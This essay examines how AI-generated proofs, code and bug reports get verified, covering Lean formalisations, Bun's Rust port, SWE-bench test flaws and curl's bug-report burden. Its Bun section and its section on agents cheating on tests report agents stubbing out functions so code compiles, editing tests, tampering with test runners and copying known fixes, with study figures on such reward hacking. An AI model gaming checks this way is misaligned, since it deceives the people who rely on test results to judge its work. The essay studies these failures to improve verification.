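The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check that the statement is what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI model could disprove that version in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof.

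Lean's conventions can cause the same trouble. Division in Lean must always return a number, so dividing by zero gives 0. The claim that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean it has a one-line proof using x = 0.

Real cases are usually subtler. Adamczewski and Bloom review an earlier project in which an AI agent settled nine formal statements covering seven Erdős problems. The agent had unambiguously solved only four of the problems. For a fifth it had settled two of the three parts, and for a sixth only a variant of the question. The seventh depended on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, which mathematicians define in several ways. The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Even if all nine formal proofs were valid, someone still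 had to read the statements to learn that the results for three of the seven problems needed qualification.

Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains, and had AI write the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18 against the original problems, but Epoch AI warns that "errors may exist" because its staff aren't Lean experts, and it has been looking for more reviewers. Like a test suite, each statement needs to be written and checked only once, however many models attempt the problem.

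Reading a statement usually takes far less effort than reading its proof, but how much less depends on the subject. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in a document that runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader can check whether the results are true by reading the formal statements and skipping most of the document. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results typically take months or years of expert review.

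Statements in mathematical physics are harder to audit. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Lean had checked about a million lines of code, but five outside physicists still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on November 10, fifteen days after the announcement. They may have spent much less time than that on the check, or more if they started before the announcement. They said they didn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, but they didn't need to in order to check the statement.

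Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving either. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, notes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. For the benchmark he therefore picked in advance problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal, though another mathematician would have picked different ones.

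### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time, is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down, and published a paper and a Lean version together.

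*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which agents found the proof after about 88 hours and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it. The second stage took about a fifth as long as the first, although the first used a different model and around 10,000 agents at once. The ratio would have been far higher if the argument had relied on as much missing background as the 1.2 million lines about points in the plane.

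Even here, the exact statement matters. The official Navier-Stokes problem consists of four statements, two in which flows always stay smooth and two in which they can break down, and a proof of any one would settle it. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved the two about breakdown, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The official wording permits such a force, but a breakdown without one would be a stronger result.

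Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page paper (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). On October 6, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code doesn't contain the argument in the 166-page paper.

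One difference is in a bound on how rapidly a function can vary. In the paper, controlling the function's first m derivatives requires control of m + 4 derivatives of its input function. The Lean version requires m + 5, so it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. The gap comes from how each proof sums an infinite series over points k in a two-dimensional grid. The paper's terms shrink like 1/|k|³, while the Lean version's shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative. Both series have a finite sum, because the number of grid points at distance r grows only in proportion to r. This doesn't suggest that the paper's bound is false, but Lean hasn't checked it. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

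Bastounis and colleagues also showed with a small example how this can mislead an author. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An author who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could conclude that the original argument was sound, and the error in the text would go unnoticed even though every program had worked correctly.

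They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous in endlessly complicated ways. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a specialist from working out in an afternoon what one particular statement means. The more limited, practical worry is that a researcher who trusts the Lean certificate and uses an intermediate result from the Navier–Stokes paper may be relying on something that nobody has verified.

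*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. So by November there was better support for the theorem than for the paper that announced it. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

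Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a stronger claim on November 20, the same day as the Riemann proof. Their 79-page paper concerns a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on November 25 that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the pair hadn't yet released. Nobody outside the two teams had reported checking that either new proof's formal statement matched the real problem. Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

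### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it groups into 372 families of results (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Lean had checked only part of this work. The manuscripts came from the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. On average, each result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These figures don't give a success rate, because one problem can lead to several manuscripts and OpenAI may have left out minor results.

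Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but neither Constantin nor Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* gives a number. OpenAI says that some results without a formal version could have issues, which it will fix quickly, and that it will add more Lean versions as they become available. It is keeping every earlier version public so readers can see what it has changed.

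Manuscripts without a Lean proof need a referee, and so take mathematicians much more work than those with one. When there is a Lean proof, someone who has read the statement and the definitions behind it can rely on the theorem, though not necessarily on the accompanying text. If 200 of the 722 lacked Lean versions, reviewing them as First Proof did would take 400 to 600 reports. The model can produce results in hours that take specialists days or weeks to read, and many of those specialists have their own work to do.

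The formal versions did speed things up. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, about three weeks after the release, and credits OpenAI's manuscripts with solving many of them at once. Astra settled only two in the September test, but OpenAI's model wasn't working under Epoch AI's limits.

Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London that same day were still complaining that AI companies had flooded their field with papers almost nobody could follow. OpenAI can fix only the errors that somebody finds, and finding errors in a manuscript without a Lean proof requires reading it.

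## Software changes checked by tests and by reviewers

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct. When programmers change one, they usually check it with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In code review, a colleague then reads the change before it goes in. Tests take minutes of computer time but cover only the cases somebody thought of. A reviewer might notice problems outside those cases, but has to spend time reading the code.

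### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers release each piece of memory themselves. Forgetting to release memory makes a program use more and more of it, and releasing it too early or twice can crash the program. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, was tired of fixing such bugs one at a time. Rust is a comparable language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects most of these mistakes.

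In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. About 50 automated workflows did the translation, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a reason to present the port favourably, though he describes several mistakes in detail.

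Most of what was needed to check Bun's port from Zig to Rust already existed. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they run the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On Debian Linux they make 1,386,826 comparisons between what Bun does and what it should do. Where no test covered a piece of code, a reviewer could compare the Rust version with the Zig original, a reference that most new programs lack.

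The compiler caught the first mistakes, about 16,000 in all. Some agents, told to get everything to compile, replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner instructed the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comments to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

When the code compiled, Bun crashed on startup. The agents then worked through the test suite, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On May 14 every test passed on all six platforms. Before adding the port to Bun's main code, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were actually running, since a skipped test doesn't count as a failure.

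Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but it passed a block of memory to a library and then immediately freed that memory, so the library would later have used memory that had already been freed.

By July 8, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a Zig statement that checks an assumption always runs, but the Rust statement that the agents chose is left out of the version that users get. In one place, that statement also contained necessary work, so pages stopped updating properly for some programmers as they edited them, although everything worked in the developers'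 own test builds. Another regression made an upgrade menu list the package "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

One regression in Bun's port from Zig to Rust involved a mistake in the old Zig code that could write one item past the end of a list. A placeholder that the agents had left in the port made the list fill up in real projects, which triggered the mistake. Rust checks such writes, so Bun stopped with an error. Bun's developers had compiled the Zig version for macOS and Linux without those checks, so on those systems it would have silently overwritten whatever came next in memory.

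Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is about one per 28,000 lines. That rate is low, but it includes only mistakes noticed before the first stable release in Rust, which *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on August 20. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed fixes for 202 issues and labelled at least nine of them as regressions in version 1.4.0. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up early, and some downloads could lose their last part. Sumner doesn't separate mistakes in the port from mistakes in the many new features that came with it, either in that list or in the 166 further fixes he announced in *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) on October 10.

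Some evidence comes from outside the project. Willison (2026) searched the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found in July that it already contained the Rust version of Bun. Prisma, a database company, had found that after a machine was paused and resumed, Bun's database connections stopped working and new queries waited forever with no error message. Prisma ran its own failure cases on both versions and chose the Rust one because it handled them.

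The port took 11 days to write and another 98 to reach a stable release, though the team spent some of that time on new features rather than checking. In total it took less than four months, compared with Sumner's estimate of a year for three engineers.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test can fail because the program has improved. One of Bun's tests gives Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expects an error, because the old version ran out of working memory at that depth. The Rust version needed less memory and read the whole file, so it failed the test. Passing the unchanged test would have required making the new version worse.

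False rejects are also common in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a fix for an issue, and the fix counts as correct if it passes tests based on the project's own fix. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 against using the benchmark to measure frontier progress, because models had seen some of the problems in training and some tests were faulty. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark).

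Bad tests cause a larger share of failures as models get better. Suppose that 16 of every 100 tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, and that a model is equally likely to succeed on any task. A model that solves 50 tasks fails the tests on 58, the 50 it got wrong and 8 it got right, so bad tests cause about one failure in seven. A model that solves 95 fails the tests on about 20, and about 15 of those solutions are correct.

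Retrying doesn't help in these cases, because the same faulty test rejects every correct attempt. For an honest agent, w in the formula for repeated tries is then zero, and the agent would keep trying until somebody looked at the test.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found far fewer false rejects. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it had maintainers of three of the projects review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found valid fixes for only one issue. But METR didn't choose the 31 at random, and it was testing older models. When a weak model fails a task, the most likely explanation is that its fix is wrong. OpenAI looked specifically at problems that models kept failing, where bad tests are more common.

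People had already screened SWE-bench Verified to try to remove tests that reject valid fixes. SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, has similar problems. OpenAI audited it in July 2026 and judged about 30% of its 731 tasks to be broken.

Such tests are easy to write by accident. Programmers usually write tests alongside a particular fix, so the tests can require details of that fix that are missing from the problem description. The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models found many examples when it turned real software changes into training tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes instructions that consist of a few words or refer to a private Slack conversation, and tests that require a typo in the output. The team had an AI judge look for bad tasks, and tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be bad, as expected from the arithmetic above.

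### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

METR ran its study mainly to look for false accepts. It asked four active maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, as if deciding whether to add them to the project. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each change came from.

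The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best score anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

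The correction for the 68% favors the models. It treats the maintainers' rejection of human work as noise, though some of it could reflect standards that had risen since. Without the correction, the gap is 35 points. The 68% also shows that people are poor verifiers. If the old changes were acceptable, the maintainers wrongly rejected almost a third of them. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since they rated the average human change as 90% of the way to acceptable.

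Some of the AI changes got the behaviour right but ignored the project's conventions or were needlessly long. Others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Only the broken or ineffective changes are clearly false accepts. A clumsy fix that works meets the specification in the tests but not the maintainers' broader one, which includes being easy to change later. The mix of problems shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't do what they were meant to do. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

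METR also expresses its results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short, but METR is confident that the tests give a much higher figure.

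Agents in the study had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to reviewers' comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and the models tested are now more than a year old. However, newer models haven't made the tests better at detecting changes that nobody would want.

A verifier that covers more of what maintainers care about takes longer to build. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June to measure whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours preparing its tasks, including a scoring guide for each one, for a total of more than 800 hours of expert work. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark that will test dozens of models, but a company that wants one change to its billing system won't pay for anything similar.

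### Agents that cheat on the tests

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. It may find the real fix online, edit the test, or write code that works only for the tested inputs. Unlike other false accepts, these happen because the agent looks for gaps in the verifier, so a gap that would rarely cause a false accept by accident can cause many.

The Qwen Team reviewed the logs of its model's attempts at software tasks for behaviour that could lead to cheating. The team flagged code fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30% of attempts. In 21% the agent searched the project's history, which can contain the later fix, and in 8% it interfered with the program that runs the tests. Attempts with such interference succeeded only 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. This may be because the team had already closed the obvious loopholes, or because agents try to interfere when they are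 stuck. Attempts in which the agent retrieved material containing the solution succeeded 72% of the time.

The team then filtered out bad tasks and monitored the agent's actions as well as whether the tests passed. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The combined share, which is the apparent success rate, fell from about 69% to 61%. Anyone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the model had got worse, even though the share of tasks it solved honestly had risen by half.

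METR ran into the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored cheating.

Some of this cheating is easy to prevent. Epoch AI's proof checker took only the text of the proof from the model's computer, and a company can likewise take only the agent's code and run the tests on a clean machine. The agent then gains nothing by editing its own copy of the tests. Hiding some tests makes it harder for the agent to fit its code to them. Neither measure detects a fix copied from the internet, so the company also has to keep a record of what the agent did. For many businesses, a copied fix that works would be fine if the licence allows it.

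### Is checking code now harder than writing it?

The Qwen Team argues from this that the old asymmetry is reversing for coding agents, because producing a sophisticated solution is now easy and verifying one reliably is the harder problem. Every verifier only approximates what people want, and people often can't say what they want until they see a result they don't want. Training widens this gap, because a model rewarded for passing a check learns to exploit the places where the check differs from what people intended.

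The team thinks a good verifier must be easy to run at scale, faithful to the user's intention and hard to fool, and that existing methods meet at most two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and capture more of the user's intention, but a strong model can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but there are never enough of them. The team proposes to keep improving the verifier as the model improves.

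Whether the asymmetry has reversed depends on whose writing time review is compared with. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change and 15 to review one. If an agent writes it in two minutes, review takes more than seven times as long as writing, so the asymmetry has reversed by that comparison. But the checking ratio, which uses the programmer's writing time, is still 15/60, or 0.25, however fast the agent writes.

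The reversal would matter more if review were taking longer, for example because agents make larger changes with subtler mistakes. The Qwen Team's figures don't show whether this is happening, because they come from training, where a model makes many attempts and learns from whatever passes. An agent at work doesn't usually learn from its employer's tests, although it may keep bad habits from training. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding how every possible program behaves, but the theorem has little bearing on whether a reviewer can check one particular change.

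Bun is a partial counterexample. The agents added about a million lines, and running the test suite could show which parts were still broken. Checking took so little work because Bun's developers had spent years writing tests, and because the port was supposed to behave exactly like an existing program. Some other jobs share these advantages. When an agent makes a program faster, developers can compare the new version's output with the old version's and time both. When it fixes a bug, a test that reproduces the bug can show that the fix works, at least for that case. The Qwen Team's argument best fits new features, which have no old version to compare with and need someone to decide what they should do before anyone can write tests for them.

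Programmers could in principle check software as strictly as Lean checks mathematics, by writing a formal specification of what a program must do and proving that the code meets it. The specification for a program that sorts a list is short. It says that the output must be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would be correct. Most software is much harder to specify. A specification for an online shop would have to settle what happens when two customers buy the last item at the same moment, or when a payment fails after the shop has set the goods aside. Programmers already make these decisions as they write the code, and stating them in logic takes about as much thought. Bun's old version ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust version crashed on it. A full specification of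 Bun would have to cover that case and thousands like it, and could easily be as long as the code. Someone would then have to read all of it to be sure that it described the right program. With AI, the proofs may take much less work, but the shop's owner would still have to decide how the program should handle cases like the last item.

### The people who read the code

Code that passes its tests therefore still needs review, and the evidence on how much this slows programmers has changed quickly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The result surprised many people because the best models at the time could pass the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR now thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the result slightly less surprising.

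The trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a second one with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that many developers were unwilling to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the results would understate the benefit. METR thought developers were probably getting more speed from AI than they had in early 2025.

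In a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, 802 developers opened 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes) as at baseline. The share that their colleagues merged and the share later reverted, or undone, both stayed flat. About twice as many changes were therefore merged, with no sign of lower quality in either rate.

But a team's merge and revert rates would also stay flat if its reviewers had started to skim. Suppose a team used to open 20 pull requests a week and spend half an hour reviewing each, for a total of 10 hours. It now opens about 42. The reviewers can either spend 21 hours a week on them or keep to 10 hours by cutting each review to about 14 minutes. If they skim, they miss more mistakes and reject fewer changes, which keeps the merge rate up. The revert rate includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Programmers often correct a mistake with another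 change instead, and some mistakes take months to appear.

Less of the extra work reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. A simple model shows what that could mean. Suppose coding takes up a share c of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

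1/(1 − c + c/2.8).

c has to be about 0.36 for that to equal 1.3. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. That work includes review, deciding what to build, testing it with customers and waiting for approval, so the figures don't show how much of the delay is due to reading code. Some of the extra activity may also be unnecessary code.

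Piirainen, a long-standing Bun user, complained in August in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Sumner had repeatedly announced release dates and missed them, starting with July 7. Bun had a backlog of more than 5,000 open pull requests, compared with 441 for React, a much better-known project. In one month an automated account had made 15,800 commits (saved changes, usually smaller than a pull request) and Sumner had made 790. Reading each automated commit for five minutes would take about 1,300 hours, or a month of full-time work for eight people. But nobody reads every commit separately, and many of the open requests may be duplicates that nobody intends to merge, so the backlog doesn't prove that review caused the delay. Piirainen blames the rewrite as a whole.

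Sumner didn't read the whole port either. At 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace, the million added lines would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. That is about a third of his estimate for writing the port by hand. Instead, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions, and read a lot of the code himself with the Zig and Rust side by side. This is far quicker, but it depends on how many differences the AI reviewers catch, which he had only sampled. Other companies rely on AI reviewers in a similar way, including OpenAI with its automated code reviewer. Security review is harder, because code with a security hole can work perfectly well.

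Rust makes part of the reading easier. Code that needs to break the language's memory rules, for instance to call a C library, has to sit inside a block marked "unsafe". About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in such blocks, so a reviewer looking for memory bugs knows where to start. Nothing marked the risky places in the Zig version, so a reviewer would have had to search all 535,496 lines. Piirainen sees the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the rewrite didn't deliver the memory safety that motivated it. In his July account, Sumner had written that 78% of the blocks were a single line long and that he expected the amount of unsafe code to fall.

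## Security flaws: easy to confirm, hard to rule out

A single input that makes a program misbehave can prove that the program has a security flaw. Passing tests can't prove that it has none unless they cover every possible input. A program that reads just two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

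An input that triggers a flaw is a witness that the flaw exists, like the odd ring of quarrels in the seating problem. That problem had a witness for either answer. For a program without flaws, the nearest equivalent is a formal proof that covers all inputs, but few programs have a specification detailed enough to write such a proof.

The data-transfer program curl has about thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In May 2026 its maintainers received an analysis by Anthropic's model Mythos that found no flaws in how curl handles memory. On September 15 a new Anthropic scanning service reported one, which the maintainers considered among curl's worst in a long time. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Unless the flaw entered the code between those dates, the first analysis had missed it.

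### Is checking generally easier than doing?

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), have argued over whether people can safely hand work to AI systems and check the results. Wentworth thinks many people believe checking is easier than doing because they have the P versus NP problem in mind. But that problem concerns only tasks whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't show that most tasks are easy to check.

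His counterexample is the halting problem. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. Suppose a checker could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

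Christiano replied that the belief comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A person who delegates work also doesn't have to judge every possible result. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop.

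The customer in these examples tolerates more false rejects to avoid false accepts. That tradeoff works well when a clear version of the work exists and the worker can easily produce it. It helps less with a web browser, because no browser is simple enough for its safety to be obvious.

Wentworth also thought that sending work back wouldn't protect against an adversary who looks for results that seem fine but aren't. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a mistake meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making a mistake carried the same penalty, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault.

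Whether a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough depends on how much damage a miss does. Suppose an agent produces ten faulty results and a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, so the reviewer will soon learn that the agent is unreliable. Now suppose a program has ten security flaws and the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all ten is only 0.9^10, or about 35%, and an attacker needs only one missed flaw. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger for a long series of small tasks than for a single task where one missed fault is ruinous.

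Christiano accepted that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything. But he pointed out that a real security flaw in code is quite easy to confirm once someone has identified it, even if it was very hard to find. AI systems could search for flaws, and people could confirm them. Another participant objected that repeatedly asking an AI for a flaw and fixing it never gives anyone a reason to believe that the code is safe. When the AI stops finding flaws, either none are left or the remaining ones are too hard for it to find.

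Wentworth also gave the example of a desk and screen that force the user to hold their neck at an awkward angle. The buyer can check the desk's size at once, but the neck pain starts later and its cause isn't obvious. He argued that people can easily delegate the properties they can easily check, but that these rarely include everything they care about. Another participant answered that hidden faults matter to the comparison between building and checking only if building a better product yourself would be easier than noticing them. Few people could build a better fridge than the one they bought without inspecting it. This reply is fair for fridges, because the maker wants satisfied customers and other buyers report faults, but it is weaker for code that an agent wrote for one customer, because nobody else is testing it.

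Christiano asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence, since it suggests that ordinary people can fail to see a flaw in one lawyer's case even after the opposing lawyer points it out. But juries can also go wrong because the evidence is poor or the jurors are biased.

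Christiano replied that people can test this by looking for cases that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. Those who believe such cases are common can try to construct some. In software, anyone who doubts a claimed flaw can ask for a demonstration. Christiano had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

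The organisers of AIxCC, a 2025 competition for AI security tools, ran something like the test he had in mind. They planted flaws in curl and other programs and had teams' tools look for them. Because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, they could see which ones each tool missed and work out its detection rate. But Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, looked at the flaws planted there and thought they were rather straightforward. A high detection rate on easy planted flaws is weak evidence that a tool will find subtle real ones, so the test only partly answers Wentworth's objection.

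Wentworth's halting example shows that checking work isn't always easier than doing it. It doesn't show that delegation is impractical, because people can choose tasks they are able to check and reject unclear results. Christiano's point about confirming flaws applies only when the reported flaw is real. To reject a false report, the reader has to show that the flaw is absent, though this is a narrower task than showing that the whole program is safe. If most reports are false, the reader spends nearly all their time on those.

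### What false reports cost the curl project

curl paid rewards to people who reported security flaws from April 2019 until January 2026. Stenberg described in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) how AI changed what the project received. By July 2025 about 20% of the reports were what he called AI slop, long and plausible accounts of flaws that didn't exist, and only about 5% of all reports that year had identified a genuine vulnerability. Three or four of the seven people on the security team looked at each report, for perhaps 30 minutes and sometimes as long as three hours each.

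If three or four people each spent half an hour on a report, it took 1.5 to 2 hours of the team's time. With one genuine flaw in 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 40 hours reading for each flaw it confirmed. In earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were genuine, the same calculation gives at most about 13 hours. In one week in July the team received eight reports. If the members shared the reading equally, each had about four reports to read, which would take two hours, and some members had only three hours a week for curl.

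The senders had much less to lose. Over its lifetime the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. A report with a one in a hundred chance of success was worth about $11 to its sender, who may have spent only a few minutes prompting a model. Willison quotes Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that using an AI model to find a "problem" is cheap and easy, while responding to it is slow and expensive.

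Stenberg tried several remedies. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that he required senders to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well because people could open a new account the next day, and public shaming worked only to some degree. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) he announced that the rewards would stop at the end of January. He had also considered charging a fee for each report, but rejected the idea because international payments would create more work and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

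Code that strangers contributed to curl caused much less trouble than reports of supposed security flaws. A proposed change has to pass about 200 automated checks before anybody looks at it, so most bad changes take up only computer time. No program could check a written description of a supposed flaw, so the team had to read each one.

### When the reports became accurate

By April the slop reports had stopped. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16% of reports were again genuine vulnerabilities, and that many more than before identified other bugs. Almost every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have helped, but the more likely main cause is that the models and the tools around them had improved. Volunteers on projects such as Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel told him that they saw the same trends, and Mozilla's account describes a similar reversal within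 a few months.

Better reports didn't reduce the work. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. He spent most of his days on them. After confirming a flaw, he had to judge how serious it was, write a fix, find when the mistake entered the code, and write a public explanation. Confirming the flaw is a small part of this work, so an accurate report can take the team longer than a false one. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so its maintainers could rest.

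Demonstrating a bug also doesn't settle whether it is a security flaw. In the second week of April the team received seven reports, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, wrote that one was a vulnerability. The others were mostly ordinary bugs, or behaviour that the documentation hadn't explained clearly. A week later he confirmed another vulnerability, then decided it was only a bug. One person who had reported a bug in 2025 appealed against a similar decision. Nobody disputed that the bug was real, and the project had already fixed it, but MITRE, the organisation that decides such appeals, took from February to late June to agree that it wasn't a vulnerability.

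### Firefox reports that came with tests

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox early in 2026. After 20 minutes, the model reported a memory flaw. One researcher reproduced it on a separate machine with the latest version of Firefox, and two more did the same before they sent it to Mozilla. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla told Anthropic to send everything in bulk without confirming each case by hand, even when Anthropic wasn't sure a crash was related to security.

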